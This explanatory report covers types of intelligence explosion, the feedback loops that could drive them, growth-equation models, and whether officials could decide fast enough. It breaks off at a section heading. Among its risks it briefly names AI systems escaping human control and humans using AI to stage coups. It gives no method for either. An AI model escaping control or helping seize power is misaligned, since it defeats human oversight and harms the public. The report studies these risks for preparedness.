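# Types of intelligence explosion and whether human decision-makers can keep pace

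## What an intelligence explosion is and why decision speed matters

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that could occur if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Advances that would otherwise take years would then take months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the term this way and contrast it with the fast but largely steady progress of the past few years. Their group includes academics and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This matters outside the laboratories because decision-makers might not be able to decide well at that speed, since a minister would still need time to read the briefing and hear objections.

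### Good's idea

The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) takes this passage as its starting point. Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea back to a 1951 text by Alan Turing, who expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly, and to a 1959 report by Good himself.

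In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out that the process repeats, which Good left implicit. One AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research and everything else. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) acknowledged that no one could foresee much about the later rounds. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

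The argument doesn't establish how quickly machines would improve. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take ten years to do it. The argument also doesn't establish when the first such machine would exist. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

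### Why most feedback loops fizzle out

An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop in which better AI helps to make better AI. Progress can be fast without one. For years AI improved quickly mainly because people added more chips, data and researchers, and progress of that kind depends on how fast those outside inputs grow.

Loops of this sort are common, but hardly any of them explode. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, released in 1959, which was the first commercially successful plain-paper photocopier. It saved researchers trips to the library, which slightly sped up research in general, including Xerox's research on its next photocopier. The paper notes that this loop died out almost instantly. Copying documents is a tiny part of designing a copier, and a better copier barely speeds up the rest of the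 work.

Computer chips are a stronger case. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. Even this loop has not led to runaway progress, because the engineers still do much of the work. Chan and colleagues think AI could differ here. As AI systems replace people on a growing share of research tasks, each software improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

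Even replacing all human researchers with digital ones would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a first generation of digital researchers that builds a successor twice as good as itself. The second generation builds one only 1.5 times as good, and the third achieves a smaller improvement still. They call the result "a flash of improvement that decelerates as soon as it begins". The gains shrink because the easy discoveries have already been made, so the better researchers face harder problems. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles output. The next round of research then starts with more than twice the capacity and takes less time than the last.

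Davidson and colleagues would also count as an intelligence explosion a single large jump in which AI researchers replace human ones, progress becomes many times faster, and the pace then stays level. That might not feel very different from continued acceleration to an official trying to keep up. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish explosions driven by better software alone from those that also need better chip designs or more chip factories.

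### Some terms from AI development

Developers first train a model and then run it. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its mistakes on an enormous collection of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main training stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model is called inference. In the report's example, a person asks for help with a trip, and the model writes an itinerary using what it learned about geography, transport and food.

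Compute is the hardware and operations that both activities use. The typical hardware is the graphics processing unit, a chip that performs many calculations at once, as the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, explains. Researchers often measure compute by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run. MacAskill and Moorhouse use estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 took about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train in 2019, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2023. That is an increase of four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which makes the later run 10,000 times as large.

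Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new training method reaches the same test score with a third of the operations, training efficiency has tripled. Running a model more efficiently lowers the price of using it. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens (words or word fragments). Less than three years later, a small Meta model that scored higher on a broad knowledge test cost about four cents for the same number of tokens. Price is only a rough measure of efficiency, since cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower it.

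Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better software. A company that doubles its chips and triples its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, physical compute rose 10,000-fold, and better training algorithms raised the increase in effective compute to between 100,000-fold and a million-fold. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that were mostly meaningless, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law.

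Under these definitions, effective compute can grow while the number of chips stays fixed, so an explosion through software alone is conceivable. A developer also needs to train a model only once to run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas human researchers must each be educated separately. Halving the compute needed to run a model therefore has much the same effect as doubling a research staff. The developer can also use the freed compute to run fewer copies that reason for longer, or smarter ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse accordingly measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much.

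### Capability, technology and industry

People often use "intelligence explosion" for three developments that need not occur together. Good combined all three in a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, in which a machine designs a better machine, an "explosion" follows, and machines take charge of "all the problems of science and technology".

In an AI capability explosion, AI systems themselves improve very quickly, which could happen almost entirely inside the data centres of a few companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technology explosion" to mean a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress across society, as AI research labour turns to medicine, materials, weapons and other fields. An industrial explosion is rapid, sustained growth in physical production. It becomes possible once AI and robots can replace most human labour, because factories could then build the parts,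 robots and eventually buildings for more factories without waiting for workers.

Each development makes the next more likely but does not guarantee it. Chan and colleagues take an explosion in capability seriously, but allow that even AI that outperforms people generally might not speed up technology very much. Experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and new products have to satisfy regulators. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an uneven technology explosion, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of drug development and particle physics. An industrial explosion would be slower to start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Once under way, it would feed back into AI, because more power plants and chip factories mean more compute.

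The distinction matters because different people would have to act in each case. In a capability explosion, company executives and any officials with access to them would first have to decide how to use or restrain a particular system. The public might not know that anything had happened. In a technology explosion, health agencies, defence ministries and courts would also have to make decisions. Rapid industrial growth would cause disputes about energy, environmental damage and the balance of power between states.

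### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about decision speed, which MacAskill and Moorhouse make at length and Chan and colleagues make more briefly, runs as follows:

1. AI progress may accelerate sharply.
2. Human institutions speed up less.
3. Decisions that are hard to reverse then arrive faster than people can consider them.
4. Some preparation must therefore come first.

The argument holds only if the acceleration happens, and Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, continued progress at current rates and a dramatic acceleration all plausible between now and 2030. Several kinds of evidence bear on which is most likely. Conceptual analysis identifies the routes an explosion could take and the delays on each. Mathematical models show what follows from given assumptions. Historical data indicate how much improvement a given amount of research effort has produced, although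 human researchers did nearly all of that research. Measurements of AI systems doing AI research are the most direct evidence, but they cover today's systems, while the argument is about their successors.

The difficulty for institutions comes from asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up while human thought, learning and official schedules lag behind. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. Digital technologies already develop faster than the rules and social norms that govern them, a mismatch known as the pacing problem. Case histories of how long governments took to act on earlier dangers give some measure of this mismatch, and simulated crises can test how officials decide under time pressure. The gap may be wider in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues observe that in cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the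 speed of AI. They argue that defence is at more of a disadvantage in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time.

Speed does less harm where people can correct their mistakes, so the argument depends on some decisions being hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term grand challenges, or "forks in the road of human progress", for developments that force the most important of these decisions. Their examples include AI systems that escape human control, new biological weapons, automated armies that let a ruler govern without anyone's consent, the legal status of digital minds, and the ownership of resources in space.

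They also give the term a formal threshold. A development qualifies if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale that runs from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is morally motivated and works together for the best outcome. Nobody can measure this, so the threshold mainly shows how wide the category is. It is wider than existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A regime that permanently seized one per cent of all resources would count, as would a tyranny that people had a slight chance of overthrowing. The definition also works for someone who cares only about the next few decades.

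Whether such decisions would crowd together depends on how much faster AI progress speeds up technology and industry, and the evidence on that consists of projections. Surveys measure whether experts expect this crowding, and exercises test how well decision-makers cope with it. Ord also raises a concern that does not depend on the number of decisions. If each new AI system is a much larger step than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that systems of intermediate power do.

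MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that highly capable AI, if it shares human aims, could help to solve some of the problems that fast progress creates. They argue that others need preparation in advance, because they arrive before such help does or because the opportunity to act closes early. An agreement to share power, for instance, is easier to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Chan and colleagues add that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

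Acting early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who move too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Chan and colleagues propose that governments prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. This would ease the dilemma but not remove it, because someone would still have to judge quickly whether the evidence had arrived. There are many such proposals, but nobody has tried one in the conditions it was designed for, so the nearest available tests are simulations and the record of emergency planning in other fields.

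## Conceptual analysis: three feedback loops and three types of explosion

How much time decision-makers would have depends partly on which work AI speeds up. AI progress comes from better software, better chips and more chips, and AI systems could eventually help with all three. In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues analysed what would happen if they did. They thought earlier discussion had focused on software and neglected explosions that also need new chips or new factories. They argue mainly from how AI development works, and support this with rough numbers.

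### The three feedback loops

In the software loop, AI takes over the research and engineering that technical staff do at companies such as OpenAI. This work includes inventing training algorithms, generating artificial training data and finding ways for a finished model to reason for longer. Better software produces a more capable AI system, which then does better software research. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Developers can make some improvements to a finished model much faster, for instance by fine-tuning it (giving it a short extra round of training).

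In the chip technology loop described by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over the intellectual work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, whose machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. The AI's research lets existing factories make better chips. AI developers use those chips to train stronger models or run more copies, which then do more chip research. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but building up a large stock takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled roughly every 12 months, which suggests that factories would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist. Developers could shorten the wait by devoting a larger share of new chips to their most advanced models.

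In the chip production loop, AI and robots also take over physical work. They mine and transport raw materials, and build and run chip factories. More factories make more chips, which support more and better AI systems, and these systems design better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build.

The loops also differ in how much progress would speed up when AI first took over the work. Forethought, which published the paper, compares them in a research note, *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025). At the time, a leading AI company had only a few hundred people doing software research. Automation could replace them with the equivalent of millions, and estimates of the resulting speed-up range from 2-fold to 20-fold, though Forethought calls them very speculative. For chips, the note draws on interviews with people who thought that an AI chip designer working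 100 times as fast as people might make hardware progress two to four times faster over the following year. Chip production would probably get the smallest initial boost, because the first new factories would take years to open.

### Why software would probably come first

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can study their own researchers at work to produce data for training AI to replace them. The companies also have a strong incentive to start with software, because improvements there bring benefits soonest.

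Chip research is also mostly intellectual work, but an AI company has less access to it. Specialists often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, inside companies that do not develop AI. The tasks are more varied, and testing an idea may require a physical experiment. Chip production involves even more varied tasks, many of them manual, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other parts of AI.

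The delays would favour software even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, because the software loop could run several times before a large batch of better chips arrived.

The loops would also stack, because the earlier ones would keep running when the later ones began. Suppose software progress has almost stopped because researchers have found most of the improvements that work on existing chips. A new chip design then makes room for software that exploits it, and a larger stock of chips makes room for methods that were too expensive before. This gives three likely types of explosion:

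- In a software intelligence explosion, better software is enough by itself, on a roughly fixed stock of chips.
- In an AI-technology intelligence explosion, progress needs AI to improve both software and chip technology, but people can still build and run the factories.
- In a full-stack intelligence explosion, progress also needs AI and robots to expand chip production.

All three types of explosion could happen in sequence, or only one or two, or none. Diminishing returns in software research would rule out only the first type.

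Davidson and colleagues expect an AI-technology explosion to be less sudden than a software explosion, even though adding a second feedback loop can only make progress faster. This is because they are comparing a world where software improvements alone are enough to cause an explosion with one where they are not, and progress has to wait for chips.

### How likely and how large

The table gives the rough estimates of Davidson and colleagues. Twelve orders of magnitude would be a trillionfold increase in effective compute.

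| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Main delays | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a model (about three months) | About 50% | About 12 |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Also fitting new technology into factories (months) and printing chips (many months) | About 75% | About 18 |
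| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and all labour for chip production | Also building factories (years) | About 90% | About 23 |

The percentages are the chances that progress would keep speeding up once AI had taken over the work, with each jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 taking less time than the last. They are not forecasts that an explosion will happen. They also exclude human bottlenecks such as regulation and conflict, which Davidson and colleagues accept would lower the chance. This omission matters a lot when estimating how much time institutions would have, because institutions are among the bottlenecks.

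The chances rise down the table because each type adds another loop. Davidson and colleagues give the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, and the chip production loop about 80%. They give chip production a high figure because, if robots can build everything that robots and chip factories need, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots raises output further. Scarce minerals could limit this growth, but in the past new techniques have more than made up for shortages.

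Economic theory gives some support to this ranking. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which AI can do essentially all work. They found that automating production alone would dramatically raise economic growth, because machines could then copy themselves, while automating research alone might not. They studied the whole economy rather than AI capability, so their finding supports the ranking but not the percentages.

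Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains the last column. The software estimate starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes that training a model to the level of top human experts will take about 10<sup>29</sup>. Software would therefore have to become 100,000 times as efficient, or five orders of magnitude, to match human learning. It could go further, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Allowing for these factors adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. If developers reach expert level with much less than 10<sup>29</sup> operations, they will already have made some of these efficiency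 gains, leaving fewer still to come.

To estimate how far chip technology could improve, Forethought uses Landauer's limit, a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. The limit is at most 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures of a bit (a single 0 or 1) per joule of energy. At about 10 erasures per operation, a chip could perform at most 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule, compared with about 10<sup>13</sup> in 2025. That leaves room for a little over six orders of magnitude of improvement, of which only about two are available within the current kind of chip technology.

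The production estimate is based on energy. AI chips used roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought made its calculation. That share could perhaps grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

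Davidson and colleagues convert these figures into jumps between generations of GPT models. Each jump took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that relationship holds, better software could provide about four such jumps, better chip technology two more, and expanded chip production on Earth nearly two more. Nobody knows whether the relationship would hold so far beyond existing systems.

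The estimates are not equally reliable, because physicists know how much energy the sun gives off but nobody knows how efficient learning can become. The paper gives the software figure as 13 in one place and 12 in another. One reader on an online forum called 13 implausible, because small children spend years building a basic model of the world and evolution has probably made that stage efficient. Davidson and colleagues agreed that the number "does sound like a lot", but said they were estimating an ultimate limit. Another reader doubted that a single number could describe software progress. A better algorithm often saves more on bigger problems, so the gain depends on what people use it for.

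A different objection was that the chip technology estimate measures operations per unit of energy, while AI developers are currently held back more by the cost of chips than by the cost of power. Cheaper manufacturing would give them more compute without any gain in energy efficiency. Davidson and colleagues accepted this and defended only the combined total for chip technology and production.

Higher limits also give progress more time to accelerate. In the years before the paper, effective compute grew about tenfold a year. Davidson and colleagues think it could conceivably double every day, roughly 100 times as fast. Some improvements to a finished model take only a day to make and test. For physical production, they point to fruit flies, which mature in about a week and lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population and its total brainpower can double in days. They acknowledge that a fly's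 brain cannot run arbitrary software. Factories may also never copy themselves that fast. The comparison suggests that rapid physical doubling is possible, but not that people could engineer it.

### Three scenarios

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways these pieces could fit together, all of which they find fairly plausible.

In the gradual scenario, AI improves software and chip designs, but the gains are too small to keep progress accelerating. Progress keeps accelerating only once AI and robots can expand chip production. This full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, because factories take a long time to build. Eventually, effective compute doubles every few months or less. Governments would have years of warning, much of it visible as construction sites, power plants and orders for machinery.

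The bumpy scenario begins with a rapid software explosion that slows after about three orders of magnitude, or one GPT-sized jump. Progress stays slower while chip technology and production catch up, then accelerates again. Officials could easily mistake the slow period for the end of the explosion, when it might be the best opportunity to prepare for the rest.

In the rapid scenario, a software explosion runs for six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI systems find faster ways to print chips and build factories, so the later loops start without a noticeable pause. This scenario leaves institutions the least time. It is still slower than the "fast takeoff" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, in which machines go from human level to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider that very unlikely, because compute is limited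 and training a new model takes months.

They note that strategists have given little thought to the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion.

### Who would control each type

A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Most of the chips and most leading developers are in the United States, so it would most likely happen there. If the leader pulled far enough ahead, power could end up with one country or even one company, and the people running that company's project might use its AI to stage a coup. Ord explains that when progress is faster, a rival a few months behind has a much less capable system, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything.

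In an AI-technology explosion, the owners of chips and algorithms would still be in direct control, but they would depend on their suppliers. Chipmaking relies on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Those companies and their governments could slow progress or set conditions, so power would be more widely spread.

A full-stack explosion would involve many more people, including the owners of mines, construction companies and power plants. China and the Gulf states might play a large part, because they can expand industry quickly and their rules are more permissive. Davidson and colleagues suggest that authoritarian countries might have a general advantage, partly because they can make their populations save and invest more. So even if power were spread across many countries, it might not be held by democracies.

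This ranking describes each type by itself, but in the bumpy and rapid scenarios a software explosion comes first. The company or country that won it could enter the later stages with far better AI than its suppliers and rivals. It might then buy, copy or forcibly take what it needed, and power might never become widely distributed.

AI companies have started designing their own chips. OpenAI began testing its first, called Jalapeño, in June 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design, the chip company Broadcom helped with connectivity and other areas, and one aim was to depend less on Nvidia. TSMC makes the chip, and Anthropic is reportedly exploring one of its own (Fortune, 2026). If this continues, chip designers such as Nvidia could lose some of their influence over an AI-technology explosion, while chip manufacturers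 and the companies that make their machines would keep theirs.

### Is three the right number?

Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary", and show how to divide each one further. Within software, improving a finished model takes much less time than training a new one. Within chip technology, a new Nvidia design can often go straight to the factory, whereas a new ASML machine has to be built and installed before it can be used. Research on basic materials can take even longer. Within chip production, assembling a factory from finished equipment is quicker than making the machines that make the equipment.

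Davidson and colleagues think each loop can move faster than the slowest of these finer parts. They think AI would take over the faster parts first, and the resulting progress would help shorten the slower ones. They also think the slowest parts often contribute little. For instance, basic materials science matters less to chip progress than chip design and ASML's research do.

That answer is weaker for ASML, which Davidson and colleagues count among the main sources of progress. On the forum, a reader pointed out that improvements to ASML's machines often require new factories and so take longer than the months the paper allows for chip technology. Davidson and colleagues agreed. The problem is more serious because only about two of the estimated six orders of magnitude of room to grow in chip technology are available with the current kind of chip, and the other four would probably need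 new machines or new factories. An AI-technology explosion could therefore start quickly on better designs and then slow to the pace of construction.

The production loop also lacks clear boundaries. The same reader expected a full-stack explosion to look more like AI labour enlarging the whole economy than like robots automating the chip industry. More chips need more electricity at the very least, and building power stations takes materials and labour. Davidson and colleagues agreed with this too.

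The scheme leaves out how money connects the loops. OpenAI describes a cycle in which more efficient chips lead to better models, then more customers and revenue, and then more spending on chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this kind of economic feedback mathematically, along with research in one field that raises productivity in others. They find that full automation of software research, combined with a little automation elsewhere, can be enough to produce explosive growth. An explosion might therefore draw on all three loops before AI had taken over the second or third, and might not fit neatly into one of the three types.

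### Evidence from chip design and robotics

By late 2026 AI was helping to design chips, which gives a partial test of the expected order. OpenAI took its Jalapeño AI chip from initial design to tape-out (when the finished design goes to the factory) in nine months, using its own models to speed up part of the work. A high-performance chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis aimed at investors, describes AI as cutting chip design cycles more generally from 18–24 months to less than a year.

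It is hard to tell how much AI sped up Jalapeño's development. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who tested the chip at OpenAI's invitation, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Part of the gap between nine months and the usual figure therefore comes from the choice of starting point. Tom's Hardware called the extent of AI's role unclear, and OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers.

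Jalapeño also shows the delay after a chip's design is finished. Design work began in mid-2024, which puts tape-out in late 2025. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems by the end of 2026 and more in 2027. The first small deployment was therefore expected about a year after the design was finished, and halving the design time again would shorten the whole process by only a few months. OpenAI built the chip to run models rather than train them, but it could still feed the loop, because more of these chips would allow a company to run more AI researchers.

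AI systems remain far from doing a chip engineer's whole job. In October 2026 Nvidia and ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI tools for chip design, released a test of AI agents on this work. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents made the test difficult on purpose and has a commercial interest in showing that general models are not enough on their own. The result still fits the view that AI will automate chip research after software research.

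The obstacles are also the ones that Davidson and colleagues predicted. Huxiu describes data as a central barrier, because most real designs stay inside chip companies and engineering experience is hard to copy. Companies are now trying to get around this. Some start-ups turn engineering feedback into training exercises that they sell to AI developers. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that OpenAI is working with Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software, on a specialised model that will operate the design tools. All three big suppliers of chip-design software sell AI agents, but Downing (2026) points out in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that older tools still check the agents' work. If these efforts succeed, the gap between the software and chip technology loops could be shorter than the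 2025 paper implied.

Physical production still looks slowest. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* observes that a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system in parallel, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to manufacture in the millions. Experts disagree about how far off full automation is. In a conversation published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could maintain and expand their own numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks this is close, while Lee thinks it may never happen. They disagree partly about the abilities of humanoid robots and the practical knowledge that workers never write down. The production loop could begin without complete self-sufficiency, since people could keep doing the tasks that robots do badly.

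Production could speed up before robots are ready. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a phase in which AI directs human workers, making them at least as productive as today's best workers. This requires only better AI and people willing to follow its instructions. Output would rise by a moderate factor before human limits stopped the growth, so some of the gains in building factories could come earlier than the order of the three loops suggests.

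The order also depends on what people choose to build. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes how the AI industry has come to concentrate on coding and AI research. That makes software more likely to come first. But Reed questions whether AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. If it did not, a software explosion might do little to speed up chipmaking or robotics, and the rapid scenario would be less likely than the bumpy one.

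AI might also change much of the economy before a software explosion begins. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* contrasts a "silent" intelligence explosion, which surprises a world much like today's, with a path on which AI first drives growth in many industries. On the second path, governments would already have experience with capable AI agents, but unemployment and new concentrations of wealth might have weakened those governments. Forethought thinks people could influence the order. Funders and developers could speed up tools that help people forecast, deliberate and coordinate, so that they are in use before AI research runs by itself.

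## Mathematical models of how AI progress could accelerate

Each improvement in AI software would give an automated research workforce more capacity, but the remaining problems would be harder. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill gave about even odds that the added capacity would outweigh the added difficulty and software progress would keep accelerating. Growth models show what those odds depend on. They also give a rough idea of how quickly the pace would change, and so how much time officials would have to react.

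### The growth equation

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Chan and colleagues write it for AI as:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

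The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas get to find as software improves, an effect called "fishing out". If β is 1 and a team of constant size takes one year to double the quality of its software, the next doubling takes two years and the one after takes four. A higher β makes the slowdown steeper.

To keep quality growing at a steady percentage rate, a field therefore has to keep adding researchers. How many it needs depends on λ/β, the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call r. In steady growth, software quality doubles r times for every doubling of research effort, so researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the workforce grew.

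### What full automation changes

E depends on hiring while people do the research, and on the quality of the software once AI does all of it. If better software means that models need less compute to run, a company can run proportionally more automated researchers on the same chips. If it instead makes training more efficient, the company gets more capable researchers, and Chan and colleagues assume that this has the same effect as a proportional increase in their number. They call this assumption potentially questionable. In both cases, E rises in proportion to A.

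Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate of software quality proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, the software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. This assumes that expert-level systems cost about as much to run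 as today's.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use the equation to calculate how quickly progress might speed up after full automation. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of central estimates that Ho and Whitfill drew from the history of three areas of AI research. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

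| Doubling of software quality | Length of this doubling, in months | Months since full automation | Pace of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

The pace of progress nearly triples in the first year, then more than triples again over the next five months, reaching ten times its starting value after about 17 months. Officials who judged the situation by its first year would expect to have far more time than they did.

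The calculation holds r constant and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and data for training. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve without limit. An older model by Tom Davidson covers both the acceleration and how it runs out. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports his March 2025 result that the most likely outcome is about three years of AI progress in one year, with as many as ten possible.

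The example may be too slow in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out the initial speedup that automation would probably bring.

The λ estimate of 1.40 is also strange, because λ is at most 1 in Jones's model, where adding researchers leads to duplicated work. At 1.40, doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The estimate may be this high because AI companies were also buying many more chips during those years, so gains from compute were attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high. Even if the ratio of 1.39 is right, setting λ to 1 and lowering β to match would lengthen the 17 months to about 23, because the speed depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio.

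### More researchers or better ones

Counting AI progress as extra researchers also has a consequence that few people in the field would believe. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in the standard model, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models.

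The paper instead tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, but it does not help with tasks that none of them can do, which require greater capability. If AI cannot choose research projects, for example, a company could run a thousand times as many AI researchers and still have to wait for a person to choose the next project.

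The objection can make an explosion look either more or less likely. Chan and colleagues note that if many mediocre researchers can't replace one exceptional researcher, a gain in capability is worth more than the standard model implies. Ord says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as roughly a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on becoming smarter instead of cheaper to run.

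### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

In the worked example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would take about 19 months in total. Taken literally, the model implies that software quality would become infinite less than two months after the pace of progress reached ten times today's. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He set out to find what produces this result and whether a more realistic model would also produce it.

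He separates three kinds of growth:

- Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period. Something that doubles every year is growing exponentially.
- Super-exponential growth is faster, because the percentage itself keeps rising.
- Singular growth is the extreme case of super-exponential growth, in which the quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date.

Economists usually use an equation that Ord writes as dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>, where k is a constant. It obscures the difference between growth that is faster than exponential and growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date, because in this equation the first always leads to the second.

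Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the threshold is the same. In the worked example both are about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, λ/β would be 2 and Ord's exponent would be 1.5.

Other equations give growth that is super-exponential but never infinite. Suppose each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of researchers (A) grows, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Growth then follows dA/dt = kA log(A). The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date. Such cases are rare among continuous equations like this one, but normal in models that account for how long each round of improvement takes.

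### Why generation time matters

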